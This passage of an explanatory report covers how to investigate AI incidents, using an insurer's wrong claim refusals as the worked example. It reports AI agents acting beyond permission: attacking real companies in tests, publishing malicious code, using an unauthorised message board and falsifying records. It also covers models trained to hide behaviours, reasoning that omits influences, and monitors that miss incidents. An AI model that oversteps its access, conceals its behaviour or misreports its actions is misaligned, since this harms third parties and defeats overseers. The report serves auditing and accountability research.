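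| Question | From the weights | From the current prompt | From stored memory or logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| How did the developer train you? | Tendencies that training left behind; facts about the model that appeared in the training text | Whatever the system prompt states | Training records, which the developer keeps and the model normally cannot read |
| What did you do in an earlier session? | Nothing, because using a model does not change its weights | Only what somebody pastes in | The record of that session, if the software retrieves it |
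| Why did you give this answer? | General knowledge of plausible reasons | In the same session, the answer, the documents and the instructions behind it | Saved reasoning, if the software retrieves it |
| How would you behave in another case? | The tendencies themselves; general knowledge about AI systems | A description of the case | Results from similar cases, if the software retrieves them |

### Questions about training

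During training, software shows the model a piece of text, measures how much probability the model gave to the words that came next, and adjusts the weights to make those words slightly more likely. It repeats this for a vast number of texts, and the procedure doesn't attach a date to any of them. The adjustments add up in the same weights, much as deposits add up in a bank balance, and nobody can work out from a balance of $4,712 which deposits produced it.

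Models memorise some passages, but reciting a passage doesn't show when or why a developer used it in training. A model tuned on an insurer's old claims letters may repeat their deadlines. If someone asks whether its training included letters from before the insurer changed its terms, its answer is a guess unless the prompt contains the training record.

Models can get their own name or developer wrong. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) found that seven of 27 models misstated their identity. Its examples include Google's Gemini-Pro identifying itself in Chinese as Baidu's Wenxin, and GPT-4 identifying itself as GPT-3. *Just Ask* (2026) found that 11 of 41 models named the wrong developer, most often OpenAI.

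According to Li and colleagues, unless the developer teaches a model its name in later training, the model identifies itself from patterns in its original training text, which often mentions famous models. Identifying its version is even harder because much of that text predates the version. Li and colleagues compared the models' outputs and concluded that those giving the wrong name were not copies of the models they named. *Just Ask* suggests that text from prominent laboratories may dominate the data used for later tuning. If some of that text came from another laboratory's model, the wrong name could be a clue to provenance.

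A system prompt can give the model its correct name, but the model may keep repeating that name after the host switches to another version. The integrator should therefore take the version from the log.

Questions about tendencies are more promising. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained models on examples of a behaviour, such as writing insecure code, without describing it to them. The models could still describe the behaviour afterwards. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026), Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff trained GPT-4.1 models on data known to make a model harmful in general, then on data known to reverse the effect. The models rated themselves as more harmful after the first round and less harmful after the second.

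In both experiments, the models' answers carried information about their weights. But the researchers had deliberately trained strong tendencies into the models, and a fault that affects one letter in 10,000 might not show up in a model's answers. The self-ratings may also reflect general hostility rather than self-knowledge, since a model that has become hostile may give hostile answers about everything, including itself.

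A developer can also train a model not to admit a behaviour without removing the behaviour. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty. At first the models often admitted the behaviour when asked. After further training not to, they rarely admitted it but still behaved the same way. A denial is therefore much weaker evidence than an admission.

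### Looking for a hidden objective

AuditBench follows the auditing game that Samuel Marks and colleagues ran in 2025. In that game, described earlier, only the team without samples of the training data failed to find a model's hidden objective. Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI investigator, which questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. It succeeded if at least one guess was correct. The table gives the results for the easiest group of models, which learned their behaviour from documents describing it and received the weaker training against confession.

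| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 40.2% |
| Chat, plus a tool that reads or alters the model's internal values (average of five tools) | 46.9% |
| Chat, plus a helper model that gives the target many different texts to continue | 86.6% |

Across all 56 models, chat alone succeeded in 35.5% of runs and the text-continuation tool succeeded in 58.0%. For models that learned their behaviour from example conversations, access to the internal values made almost no difference. A tool meant to push the models towards honesty lowered the overall success rate to 22.3%.

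The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and it often failed to make use of evidence that its tools had found. A skilled person might get more out of the internal values. AuditBench also gave the investigator no training data, so it doesn't test the kind of access that mattered most in the 2025 game. Still, the two exercises suggest that an auditor who has to choose should ask for samples of the training data before asking for the weights. (Whether the auditor has a right to either depends on the audit agreement.)

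Some behaviours, such as flattery, were easy to find in ordinary replies without the system admitting to them. An auditor who has the policies could spot wrong deadlines the same way.

### Traits that the training data does not show

Even inspecting the training data may not reveal where a tendency came from. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described an effect they named subliminal learning. As *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises it, the researchers instruct one model, the teacher, to be obsessed with cats and have it continue sequences of numbers. They then train a second model, the student, on those numbers. The student sometimes picks up the obsession, even though the numbers never mention cats.

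Filtering does not reliably prevent this. According to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), the original experiments threw out 23% to 38% of the number data for breaking format rules, and the trait still passed to the student. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), the teacher faithfully paraphrased ordinary text, and two of five traits passed strongly, two weakly and one not at all. All five were preferences for animals, so a tendency to shorten deadlines may not pass in the same way.

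The effect also depends on the models and the method. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirmed the effect but found almost none in one of the models it tested. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* argues that it comes from training only a small set of extra weights, the adapters described earlier, and disappears when the whole model is trained. If so, an integrator that uses adapters because they are cheaper could still encounter it.

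If the integrator tunes its product on letters that another model drafted, the product could pick up a tendency of that model that staff could not see, even if they reviewed and approved every letter. The tuned model could not identify the source either, because its training text did not mention it. The handoff record should therefore include the name of the model that generated any tuning data.

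### Questions about an earlier session

Suppose an insurer asks the product why it gave Mrs Okafor 30 days to appeal last March. That session did not change the model's weights, so the model has no record of it unless the software retrieves her file. Without the file, it may still reply that it misread the policy and is sorry. If the insurer quoted this reply to her as an explanation, it would be giving her a made-up reason.

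Models also sometimes accept false claims about their own past. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave 12 models 498 multiple-choice questions and falsely told them that they had chosen a particular wrong answer in a previous conversation. In 650 of 5,976 runs, about 11%, the model switched to that answer. Some of those switches may have happened by chance, since any change to a prompt can change the result. But an investigator who asks "Why did you shorten the deadline in March?" is likewise telling the model about the event it is supposed to recall.

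Some products have a memory feature that saves notes from one session and adds them to the prompt of the next. The model can then describe the earlier session, to the extent that the notes are accurate and complete. An investigator should read the notes, and preferably the full log, directly. A model can help search a long log, provided it cites the entries so that someone can check them.

### Questions about reasons

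Asking for a reason makes more sense while the session is still open, because the policy passages and instructions are still in the prompt. Many models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The chain of thought can leave out something that changed the answer, even though it looks like a record of how the model reached it.

The usual test is to plant a hint in a question and check whether the model's written reasoning mentions it. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic did this with multiple-choice questions in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Young reports their main result: when a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%.

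Young then repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, some of them released in early 2026. Each model answered a question without a hint, then again with a hint pointing to a wrong option, such as a claim that a Stanford professor preferred it. If the model switched to that option, another model judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. The judge found an acknowledgement in 69.7% of the 10,276 switches. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

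How often the reasoning mentioned a hint also depended on the kind of hint. It mentioned 79.4% of the hints that claimed to come from a stolen answer key, 53.9% of the professor's opinions, and 35.5% of the false claims about an earlier conversation. The reasoning was therefore least likely to mention ordinary social influences, which a claims letter is more likely to involve.

These percentages depend heavily on the judging method. The overall rate was 82.6% under a second method, which combined keywords with a panel of three models. For Qwen3.5-27B, the two methods gave 68.3% and 98.9%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, compared with 39% in 2025. Young's hints were more explicit and his judge more lenient, which probably explains part of the difference, so it would be a mistake to read the higher figure as progress.

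*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to the test, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a professor's opinion might lead the model to reconsider an option, and its reasoning might then give the argument that decided its answer. The objection is fair, but an explanation that leaves out the prompt's influence will not help the integrator find a fault in the prompt, even if the rest is faithful.

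The booklet with two appeal periods shows how this could happen. If asked why a letter says 30 days, the model might answer that page 2 of the booklet gives 30 days. That answer is true, but it leaves out the integrator's request for brevity, without which the error almost disappeared. The model also can't mention that its previous version got the same letters right, because nothing in the session contains that comparison.

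Someone who reads only the final answer sees even less. In a rougher count based on keywords, Young found that about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young calls this suppression, although a short answer might omit the hint because nobody asked for reasons. Either way, the integrator should save the reasoning with each draft if the host supplies it.

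### Whether a model can observe its own workings

A model could give better explanations if it could report on its internal processing. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested whether models can do this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), and the company first published the experiments in 2025. He recorded the pattern of activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes as it processes text, linked to a word such as "dust". He then added that pattern to the model's activations while it answered a prompt unrelated to the word. The prompt explained that a researcher might inject a "thought" and asked whether the model noticed one.

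At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 reported the injection and named the right concept in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to notice one. When the prompt didn't explain the experiment and asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, two of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the injection.

Another of Lindsey's experiments bears more directly on whether a model can report its reasons. He forced the model to output the word "bread" where it made no sense. In the next turn, the model called the word an accident. When he also added the "bread" pattern to the model's activations from before the word appeared, the model said it had intended the word. An explanation given in the same session can therefore depend partly on the earlier processing. But the manipulation also produced a false claim of intent, since Lindsey had supplied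 the word in both cases.

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) doubt that the models specifically detect injected thoughts. They added trials in which they left the activations unchanged but wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had detected real injections fairly well, often labelled these trials as injections too. When the researchers added "the prompt was manipulated" as a possible answer, Llama performed close to chance. The models may detect only that something is odd. Singh and colleagues could not run the test on Lindsey's Claude models, which might do better.

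*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) repeated Lindsey's experiment on open models and found some evidence of introspection beyond what its controls could explain, but the results depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) tested whether a model can report its own temperature, the setting that controls how much its output varies. Models did no better than other models that read the same text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls the evidence on introspective access mixed.

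Even if Lindsey's interpretation is right, his best result is one success in five, with a strong artificial signal and a model that had been told what to look for. The result is scientifically interesting, but an insurer could not base an explanation to a policyholder on it.

### Questions about another case

The insurer may also want to know how the product would handle a new kind of claim. There is some evidence that a model can predict its own output. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models questions such as what the second character of their reply to a given prompt would be. Without training for this task, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. The researchers then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and trained other models on the same examples.

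After training, Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a stronger model, predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o also predicted its own behaviour better than Llama did, at 49.4% against 36.6%. After further training changed GPT-4o's behaviour, its predictions matched the new behaviour more often than the old.

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects that two models with different training may be bad at imitating each other, which would make each better at predicting itself without any introspection. Testing in both directions rules out one model being stronger as the explanation, but doesn't fully answer this objection. Singh and colleagues add that the model may be running the prompt internally and reading off the result. That would be fine for the insurer if it worked on letters, but it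 probably wouldn't, because the trained models failed on longer outputs, such as predicting the sentiment of a film review they would write. When predicting whether a follow-up question would make Llama change its answer, Llama was right 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%.

An insurer instead needs a prediction of how often the product will get something wrong across many letters. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested predictions of this kind on 12 model set-ups and nine sets of behaviour, including caving in to pressure, lying and breaking a company's policy. They measured how often each model misbehaved in different situations, asked it to predict those rates, and calculated the correlation between the two. A correlation of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly with the measured rates, and 0 means no relation.

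| Basis of the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's answer about itself, with the exact test questions in front of it | 0.24 |
| The model's answer about "capable AI agents in general", with the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, with the same questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

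Models' answers were no less accurate when the question did not refer to the model itself. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that the answers reflect a general picture of how AI assistants behave, learned from text about them. Asking about the model itself only made the answers more flattering. Models working from a description estimated their own rates of harmful behaviour at about 15 percentage points below those of AI agents in general.

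Both studies could be right. A model can work out its reply to one prompt while answering, which may be how Binder and colleagues' models succeeded. But it can't work out its error rate over 2,000 letters from a single run. When Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on those models' own records, the models got better at narrow predictions, but the training also changed the behaviour they were predicting.

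The leading models were not detectably better than smaller ones at predicting their own behaviour, although the results were too uncertain to rule out a small improvement. Some also misbehaved so rarely in the agent tests that there was almost no misbehaviour to predict. So a reassuring answer from a well-behaved model may well be true, but the insurer could have guessed it without asking.

### When a self-report is worth having

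A system's self-report can help investigators decide where to look first, but they should check it against records and not treat it as proof.

| Question | Worth asking? | What to check the answer against |
|---|---|---|
| How did the developer train you? | For possible tendencies, yes; for data, dates or version, no | A test for the tendency; the handoff record |
| What did you do in an earlier session? | No | The log, which makes the question unnecessary |
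| Why did you give this answer? | Yes, in the same session | A rerun with the suspected cause removed |
| How would you behave in another case? | Only when nobody can run the case | Measured results from a similar model, then a real test as soon as possible |

The question about reasons is the most useful of the four, because a wrong answer wastes little time. If the model's answer attributes the wrong deadline to page 2 of the booklet, the integrator can remove that page and rerun the claim 20 times in a few minutes. If the wrong deadline persists, it can drop that explanation and look for the cause using methods that don't rely on the model's answers.

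Asking a system the same question repeatedly is a poor way to check its answer. Blandfort and Pawar's models gave much the same predictions each time, but those predictions were still mostly generic. When the insurer cannot test a case, it should at least ask how often AI systems in general would make the mistake, because that wording removes much of the system's bias in its own favor.

Any self-report in the incident file needs a label such as "model's own account, unchecked" and the question that prompted it. Otherwise, someone who opens the file six months later may mistake a fluent guess for a finding and send it to a policyholder.

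## Reconstructing what happened and explaining it to the people affected

A policyholder who complains wants to know what happened in one case. Finding that out takes a different kind of investigation from testing the system on many claims at once, which is how an integrator can find a fault.

Suppose that on 9 September 2026 an insurer refuses Mr Brandt's claim for water damage. The damage came from a burst pipe in his kitchen, which his policy covers, but the refusal letter says the policy excludes water damage. He complains on 2 November. By then the insurer has four possible causes to consider: a model update, an edit to the integrator's prompt, a new edition of the policy booklet, and a claims handler's edit to the draft.

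### From the complaint to a finding

1. Freeze the records. Each firm copies everything it holds about the letter, stops automatic deletion and stores a hash of each file somewhere else.
2. Fix the model version. The integrator takes the exact version from the letter's log.
3. Build a timeline. It shows when each change reached this letter and where each date comes from.
4. Replay the case. The integrator runs the same version, prompt, passages and settings many times.
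5. Vary one factor at a time. It restores the old model alone, then the old prompt alone.
6. State what remains unknown, in the same document as the finding.

The integrator may be unable to replay the case if the laboratory has withdrawn that version. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, but the promise does not give customers a right to run them. The integrator may have to ask the laboratory to do the replay.

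For Mr Brandt's letter, the timeline might look like this:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September | Integrator moves this insurer from model version 5.2 to 5.3 | Integrator's change log |
| 3 September | Integrator edits its prompt to ask for shorter letters | Prompt history |
| 7 September | Insurer issues a new booklet | Insurer's document store |
| 9 September, 10:12 | Product drafts the refusal | Letter log |
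| 9 September, 10:19 | Handler edits and approves it | Edit history |
| 10 September | Search software loads the new booklet | Integrator's search log |
| 2 November | Mr Brandt complains | Complaints file |

The timeline rules out the new booklet as the cause, because the search software was still using the old one when the product drafted the letter. An investigator who checked only the insurer's document store might have blamed the new edition. The handler didn't introduce the error either. The saved draft already refused the claim, and she changed only the greeting, although she did approve the incorrect letter. According to the log, the model received both the exclusion on page 3 and the burst-pipe exception on page 4.

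That leaves the model and the prompt. The integrator runs the case 100 times as it stood on 9 September and gets 38 wrong refusals. With the old model and the new prompt it gets 5, and with the new model and the old prompt it gets 34. The model update therefore mattered a great deal, but the prompt edit probably mattered little, since the difference between 38 and 34 could easily be chance.

The replays still can't prove that the update caused this particular refusal, because the old version sometimes made the same mistake. For every 38 wrong refusals the new version produces, the old version would have produced about 5. The finding should therefore be that the update very probably caused the error, but that nobody yet knows why the new version makes the mistake more often. Only the laboratory could investigate that.

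Changing one factor at a time can also separate two explanations that fit the same records. In a later assessment of the incidents in Irregular's test environments, Anthropic (2026) replayed parts of the transcripts with small edits. The model Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company whose name nearly matched the fictional target's. It might have done so because it didn't take the company seriously as a real business, or because it assumed it had permission.

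| What the researchers added to the transcript | Replays in which the model acted against the company |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| A registration record showing a business several years old | 67% |
| A notice from the company's system that access was not permitted | 23% |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

More evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, while evidence that the model lacked permission made a large one. In most of the remaining 23%, the model only read information. This suggests that the assumption about permission mattered more. Anthropic used another model to grade the replays, and it trusts comparisons like these more than any single percentage because tendencies in the grading affect every row.

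Anthropic also had to correct its first account. In July it reported that its models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. It later wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based only on the models' own statements. The insurer could make the same mistake if it wrote its first report on Mr Brandt's letter before the replays were finished.

### Why a replay may differ from the original

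Some of the variation comes from the random choice of words. Setting the temperature to zero makes the software always pick the most probable next fragment, but some variation remains. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A server processes several customers' requests together, and the number of requests in the group can change the order of addition. If two fragments are almost equally probable, the tiny difference in the total can change which one is picked, and the rest of the text may then differ too.

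Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab measured this in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). They sent a model the same request 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies. The replies were identical for the first 102 fragments and then began to diverge. After the researchers rewrote the calculations so that group size no longer mattered, all 1,000 replies matched. A customer of a hosted model usually cannot make that change.

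Other differences come from the material around the model. The system prompt may include today's date. Mr Brandt's file now contains his complaint, which would reveal the answer, so the integrator has to restore the file as it stood on 9 September. The host may have changed a filter or the precision of the weights. If the system used outside tools, the investigator also has to imitate their replies. Anthropic had a Claude model do this in its longer replays and warns that the imitation may produce unrepresentative behaviour.

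Leaving out earlier steps can change the result even more. In another of the incidents, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious code on the public internet while repeatedly describing its surroundings as simulated. Anthropic later showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from that run in isolation, and the copies judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly reached that conclusion in its reasoning for only about 1% of its actions. An investigator who tested only isolated pieces would have greatly overestimated how careful the model had been during the run.

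A replay of a long session should preserve the order of the messages as well as their content, because the timing of a message can change what the model does. When Anthropic inserted a reminder of the task's limits immediately before the model's next action, the model stopped in 90% of replays. It stopped in 40% when three of its own turns came between the reminder and the action.

A transcript can accurately record what happened and still be a poor guide to what the model would usually do. A third model, built for internal research, ended its attack when it realised that its target was real. Anthropic's first report treated this as an encouraging sign, but when researchers replayed the run from that point, the model stopped only about 5% of the time.

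For the same reason, the insurer cannot dismiss Mr Brandt's complaint just because replays of his case produce the correct decision. Even if the integrator ran his case 100 times without a wrong refusal, the true rate of wrong refusals could be as high as 3%. The saved letter would still be the best evidence of what the insurer sent him.

### Which record separates which causes

With four suspects, there are six pairs to tell apart. The table assumes that the insurer still has the letter it posted.

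| Possible causes | Record that separates them | What nobody can decide without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model update or prompt edit | The version of each behind the letter, and a working copy of the old model | Which change raised the error rate, if both arrived together |
| Model update or changed booklet | The passages that the software retrieved | Whether the model misread the right page or never received it |
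| Model update or handler's edit | The draft before editing | Whether the refusal came from the model or the handler |
| Prompt edit or changed booklet | The full prompt with its passages, and the previous prompt and booklet | Whether the instructions or the source text changed the answer |
| Prompt edit or handler's edit | The draft, and the old prompt for a replay | Whether the prompt produced the wording or the handler shortened the letter herself |
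| Changed booklet or handler's edit | The draft, its passages and the handler's note of the page she checked | Whether she introduced the error or copied it from the booklet |

The draft is the most useful single record because it helps with three of the six pairs. It is also easy to lose, since a firm may keep only the letter it posted. Without the draft, the handler can say that the software refused the claim, the integrator can say that the handler did, and each may believe their own account.

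Other letters can then provide indirect evidence. If the same wording appears in refusals that ten different handlers approved, the software is the more likely source. If it appears only in this handler's letters, she may have added it. But other letters can't establish where the wording in Mr Brandt's letter came from, so the insurer should give him the benefit of the doubt and not discipline the handler on that basis.

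If the old model is no longer available, the integrator could still test the prompt edit by running the new model with both prompts, but it could not measure how much worse the new model was than the old one. If it has saved results from an earlier test on similar claims, it can compare those, but they come from other policyholders' cases.

### Two investigations of AI tests

Once the firms know what went wrong for Mr Brandt, they have to look for other policyholders with the same problem. In two investigations in 2026, the investigators had to establish whether they had all the relevant records. Both investigations concerned tests of AI models rather than deployed systems, and both laboratories had kept far more records than most insurers would.

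In July, Anthropic used AI agents to search 141,006 test runs. The search missed a set of transcripts in which the models also had internet access. Anthropic found the set in August while assembling files for METR, and it contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, three months before the one Anthropic had reported as the earliest. The missing transcripts were apparently never among the 141,006, in which case reading those more carefully would not have uncovered the incident.

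Anthropic then ran the search mentioned earlier, which covered about 481 million transcripts, including some from training runs and tests unrelated to cybersecurity. An initial scan selected the 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%) that showed simple signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed them. Anthropic reports that the search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

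Finding all four again is a useful check, but four is a small sample. A search that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. The reviewer could also miss the same things as the models it reviewed. In separate tests, Anthropic found that some new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to treat its surroundings as simulated.

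The insurer's first check is to compare the number of letters it posted with the number of log entries. If it posted 2,000 letters in September and the log has 1,940 entries, even a perfect search of the log would miss 60.

For the second investigation, two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they could establish about the July attack on Hugging Face. They worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million entries on a message board that the agents had used without permission.

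They could not query the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents involved, and OpenAI stated that its own researchers couldn't either. The investigators could therefore build a timeline and read the agents' reasoning, but they could not replay the main model's decisions under changed conditions. (METR has called for investigators to be able to run the models involved, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.)

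The first batch of transcripts was also too narrow. OpenAI had selected about 285 transcripts by looking for signs of the intrusion. For the third visit it supplied 1,196, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. Wijk and colleagues then took 100 messages at random and tried to find the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their files accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Parts of many transcripts were missing, so they estimated that the files recorded a little over 90% of that activity.

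This test would work for claims letters too. The insurer could pick 100 posted letters at random and look for the log entry behind each. Sampling from the log instead would miss any letter that left no entry.

The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the investigators had to estimate them. Agents had also falsified parts of some records, though the cases the investigators found were small and obvious.

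The three investigators couldn't read that much material in six days, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, but they made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about. Wijk called the analysis "very credulous" in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. The investigators found no sign that the agents had lied to them, but were not confident that they would have noticed a lie.

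OpenAI set the period under review and could remove non-public information from the published report. The investigators took no payment and marked where removals affected their conclusions. The Indian Express notes that they focused on one week of a two-month episode, while OpenAI's report covered the whole episode in less depth.

Anthropic has since given METR broader access for an initial eight weeks, including to its staff and to transcripts from outside the dates of its incidents. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR published a report on Anthropic on 5 November, but it concerned the pace of the company's research. METR does not appear to have published its findings on the incidents by then.

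### When nobody knows where a model came from

An investigator may also find that the handoff record has disappeared. Suppose the integrator bought a tuned model from a small firm that has since closed, and nobody can say which base model the firm used. If somebody saved a hash of the original file, a comparison takes seconds. Otherwise, several technical tests can recover part of the model's history.

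A model fingerprint is a pattern in a model's replies that distinguishes it from other models. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) sends a model a few chosen questions and compares its replies with those of known models. With eight questions, it identified 42 model versions with more than 95% accuracy. It can only test a model that is still running, so it can't identify which model wrote an old letter. If a version is missing from its reference collection, the best it can do is label that version unknown.

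Another test checks whether a host is serving the model it claims to serve. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares samples of a service's replies with samples from the published weights. It found that 11 of 31 services offering Meta's Llama models gave measurably different replies. The difference could have an ordinary cause, such as lower numerical precision. With about ten samples per prompt, the test typically had a 77% chance of detecting the kinds of change studied, so finding no difference is fairly weak evidence that the host is serving the model it claims.

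An integrator can prepare for both tests by sending the model a fixed set of questions every month and saving the replies. If a dispute arises a year later, the integrator will have those replies to compare, even if the laboratory has withdrawn the model.

Tests of descent check whether one model was derived from another. Training starts from random weights, and a model that a firm has tuned rather than trained from scratch keeps traces of its base model's starting weights. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) compares the weights of two models, then repeats the comparison many times after shuffling one model's internal units, which leaves its behaviour unchanged. If the models match far better before shuffling than after, the match is unlikely to be due to chance. The test correctly identified every related pair among 210 pairs of models with the same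 design.

That method needs both models' weights. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that needs only the models' replies, and checks whether two models agree more often than unrelated models do. The test found 80% to 90% of the models that were derived from another, and 90% to 95% of the models it labelled as derived really were. The models tested had at most four billion weights, so these figures may not hold for the largest models. Neither method can show who tuned the model, when, or with what examples.

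Training-data attribution is used to look for the training examples that led to a particular output. It normally requires the weights and the training data, so only the developer, or someone with the developer's permission, can do it. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang and colleagues, 2024) applied it to a model with eight billion weights. The examples that most influenced an answer often did not state the fact in question, and an ordinary keyword search was better at finding examples that did. For Mr Brandt's letter, the integrator could start by searching its tuning examples for burst-pipe refusals, which would take very little effort.

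Reconstruction is harder if the training data has gone. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan and colleagues, 2024) tested methods for telling whether a model had been trained on a given text. In most settings, they barely outperformed guessing. An integrator that has lost its list of the letters used to tune its model is therefore unlikely to recover it with these tests, although letters repeated many times in the training data might be easier to detect.

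### Who has a right to an explanation

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to have the deployer explain certain decisions based on a high-risk AI system's output. The right covers most systems listed in Annex III and applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. According to *EU AI Act Article 86*, the right applies even if a human made the final decision.

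Article 86 appears to have applied since 2 August 2026, when the Act became generally applicable according to FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Digital Omnibus, does not change that article's date, but it postpones the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, which contain the rules that classify a system as high-risk. Those rules start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, so the right in Article 86 probably has little or no practical effect before then.

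Some people may wait longer, because the exemption for older high-risk systems covers operators' obligations under the Act as a whole, which seems to include Article 86. A person refused health cover in 2029 using a system from 2026 might have no right to this explanation if nobody had significantly changed the system's design.

Article 86 would not help Mr Brandt either, because Annex III's entry on insurance covers only life and health policies, and he has a home policy. According to Lehtmets (2026), the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 also discuss how to treat home insurance. But the guidelines interpret the Act's list and cannot add to it.

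He may have an older right under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the AI Act leaves in place, as the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms. Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain fully automated decisions about them. In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice explained what this means in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-scoring firm.

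A mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her credit too weak. She asked the firm how it had reached that result. The Court held that the firm had to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied, clearly enough for her to understand which of her data it had used and how. Telling her how different data would have changed the result might be enough, but a mathematical formula or a detailed description of every step would not.

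Dun & Bradstreet had claimed trade secret protection. The Court held that a firm making this claim must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the two sides' interests. National law cannot give trade secrets automatic priority. An integrator that refuses to reveal its prompt may therefore have to show it to an authority, even if the policyholder never sees it.

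The ruling may help Mr Brandt if the handler approved drafts without reading them, because he could then argue that the decision was fully automated. It was not fully automated if she checked the policy and decided for herself. In 2023 the same court held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision when another firm "draws strongly" on it. The edit history and the time the handler spent on the draft could therefore become evidence.

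In the United States, lenders and some other firms must send an adverse-action notice when they turn someone down. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender generally must respond within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If it refuses, it must give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not specific enough, and the rule makes no exception for complicated models.

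The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires a different notice when a firm relies on a consumer report, including for insurance underwriting. The notice identifies the agency that supplied the report and tells the person how to get a copy and dispute it. Neither law normally covers a denied insurance claim. State insurance rules are more relevant, and many follow a model law that treats failing to explain a denial promptly, reasonably and accurately as an unfair practice.

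| Rule | Who explains | What the suppliers must provide |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 86 | Deployer | The system's provider must supply instructions that help the deployer interpret outputs |
| GDPR, Article 15 | The firm that decides why and how to use the personal data | A supplier processing data on that firm's behalf must help it answer requests |
| Regulation B | Lender | Nothing directly to the applicant; the lender needs usable reasons from its vendor |
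| Fair Credit Reporting Act | The firm that took the decision | The reporting agency must show the person her file on request |
| State claims-handling rules | Insurer | Usually nothing; the insurer has to obtain it by contract |

None of these rules normally requires the laboratory to write to the policyholder. For a high-risk system, the written agreement described earlier may still require the laboratory to help the integrator write proper instructions. For Mr Brandt's letter, the insurer would want the laboratory to provide, through its contract with the integrator, a description of what changed between the two model versions and access to the older one for the replay.

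*EU AI Act Article 86* states that deployers risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. That seems doubtful as a general rule, because Article 86 is not on the Act's list of duties that carry those fines. Member states can set their own penalties, and the AI Office has wider powers over the systems it supervises.

### An explanation for Mr Brandt

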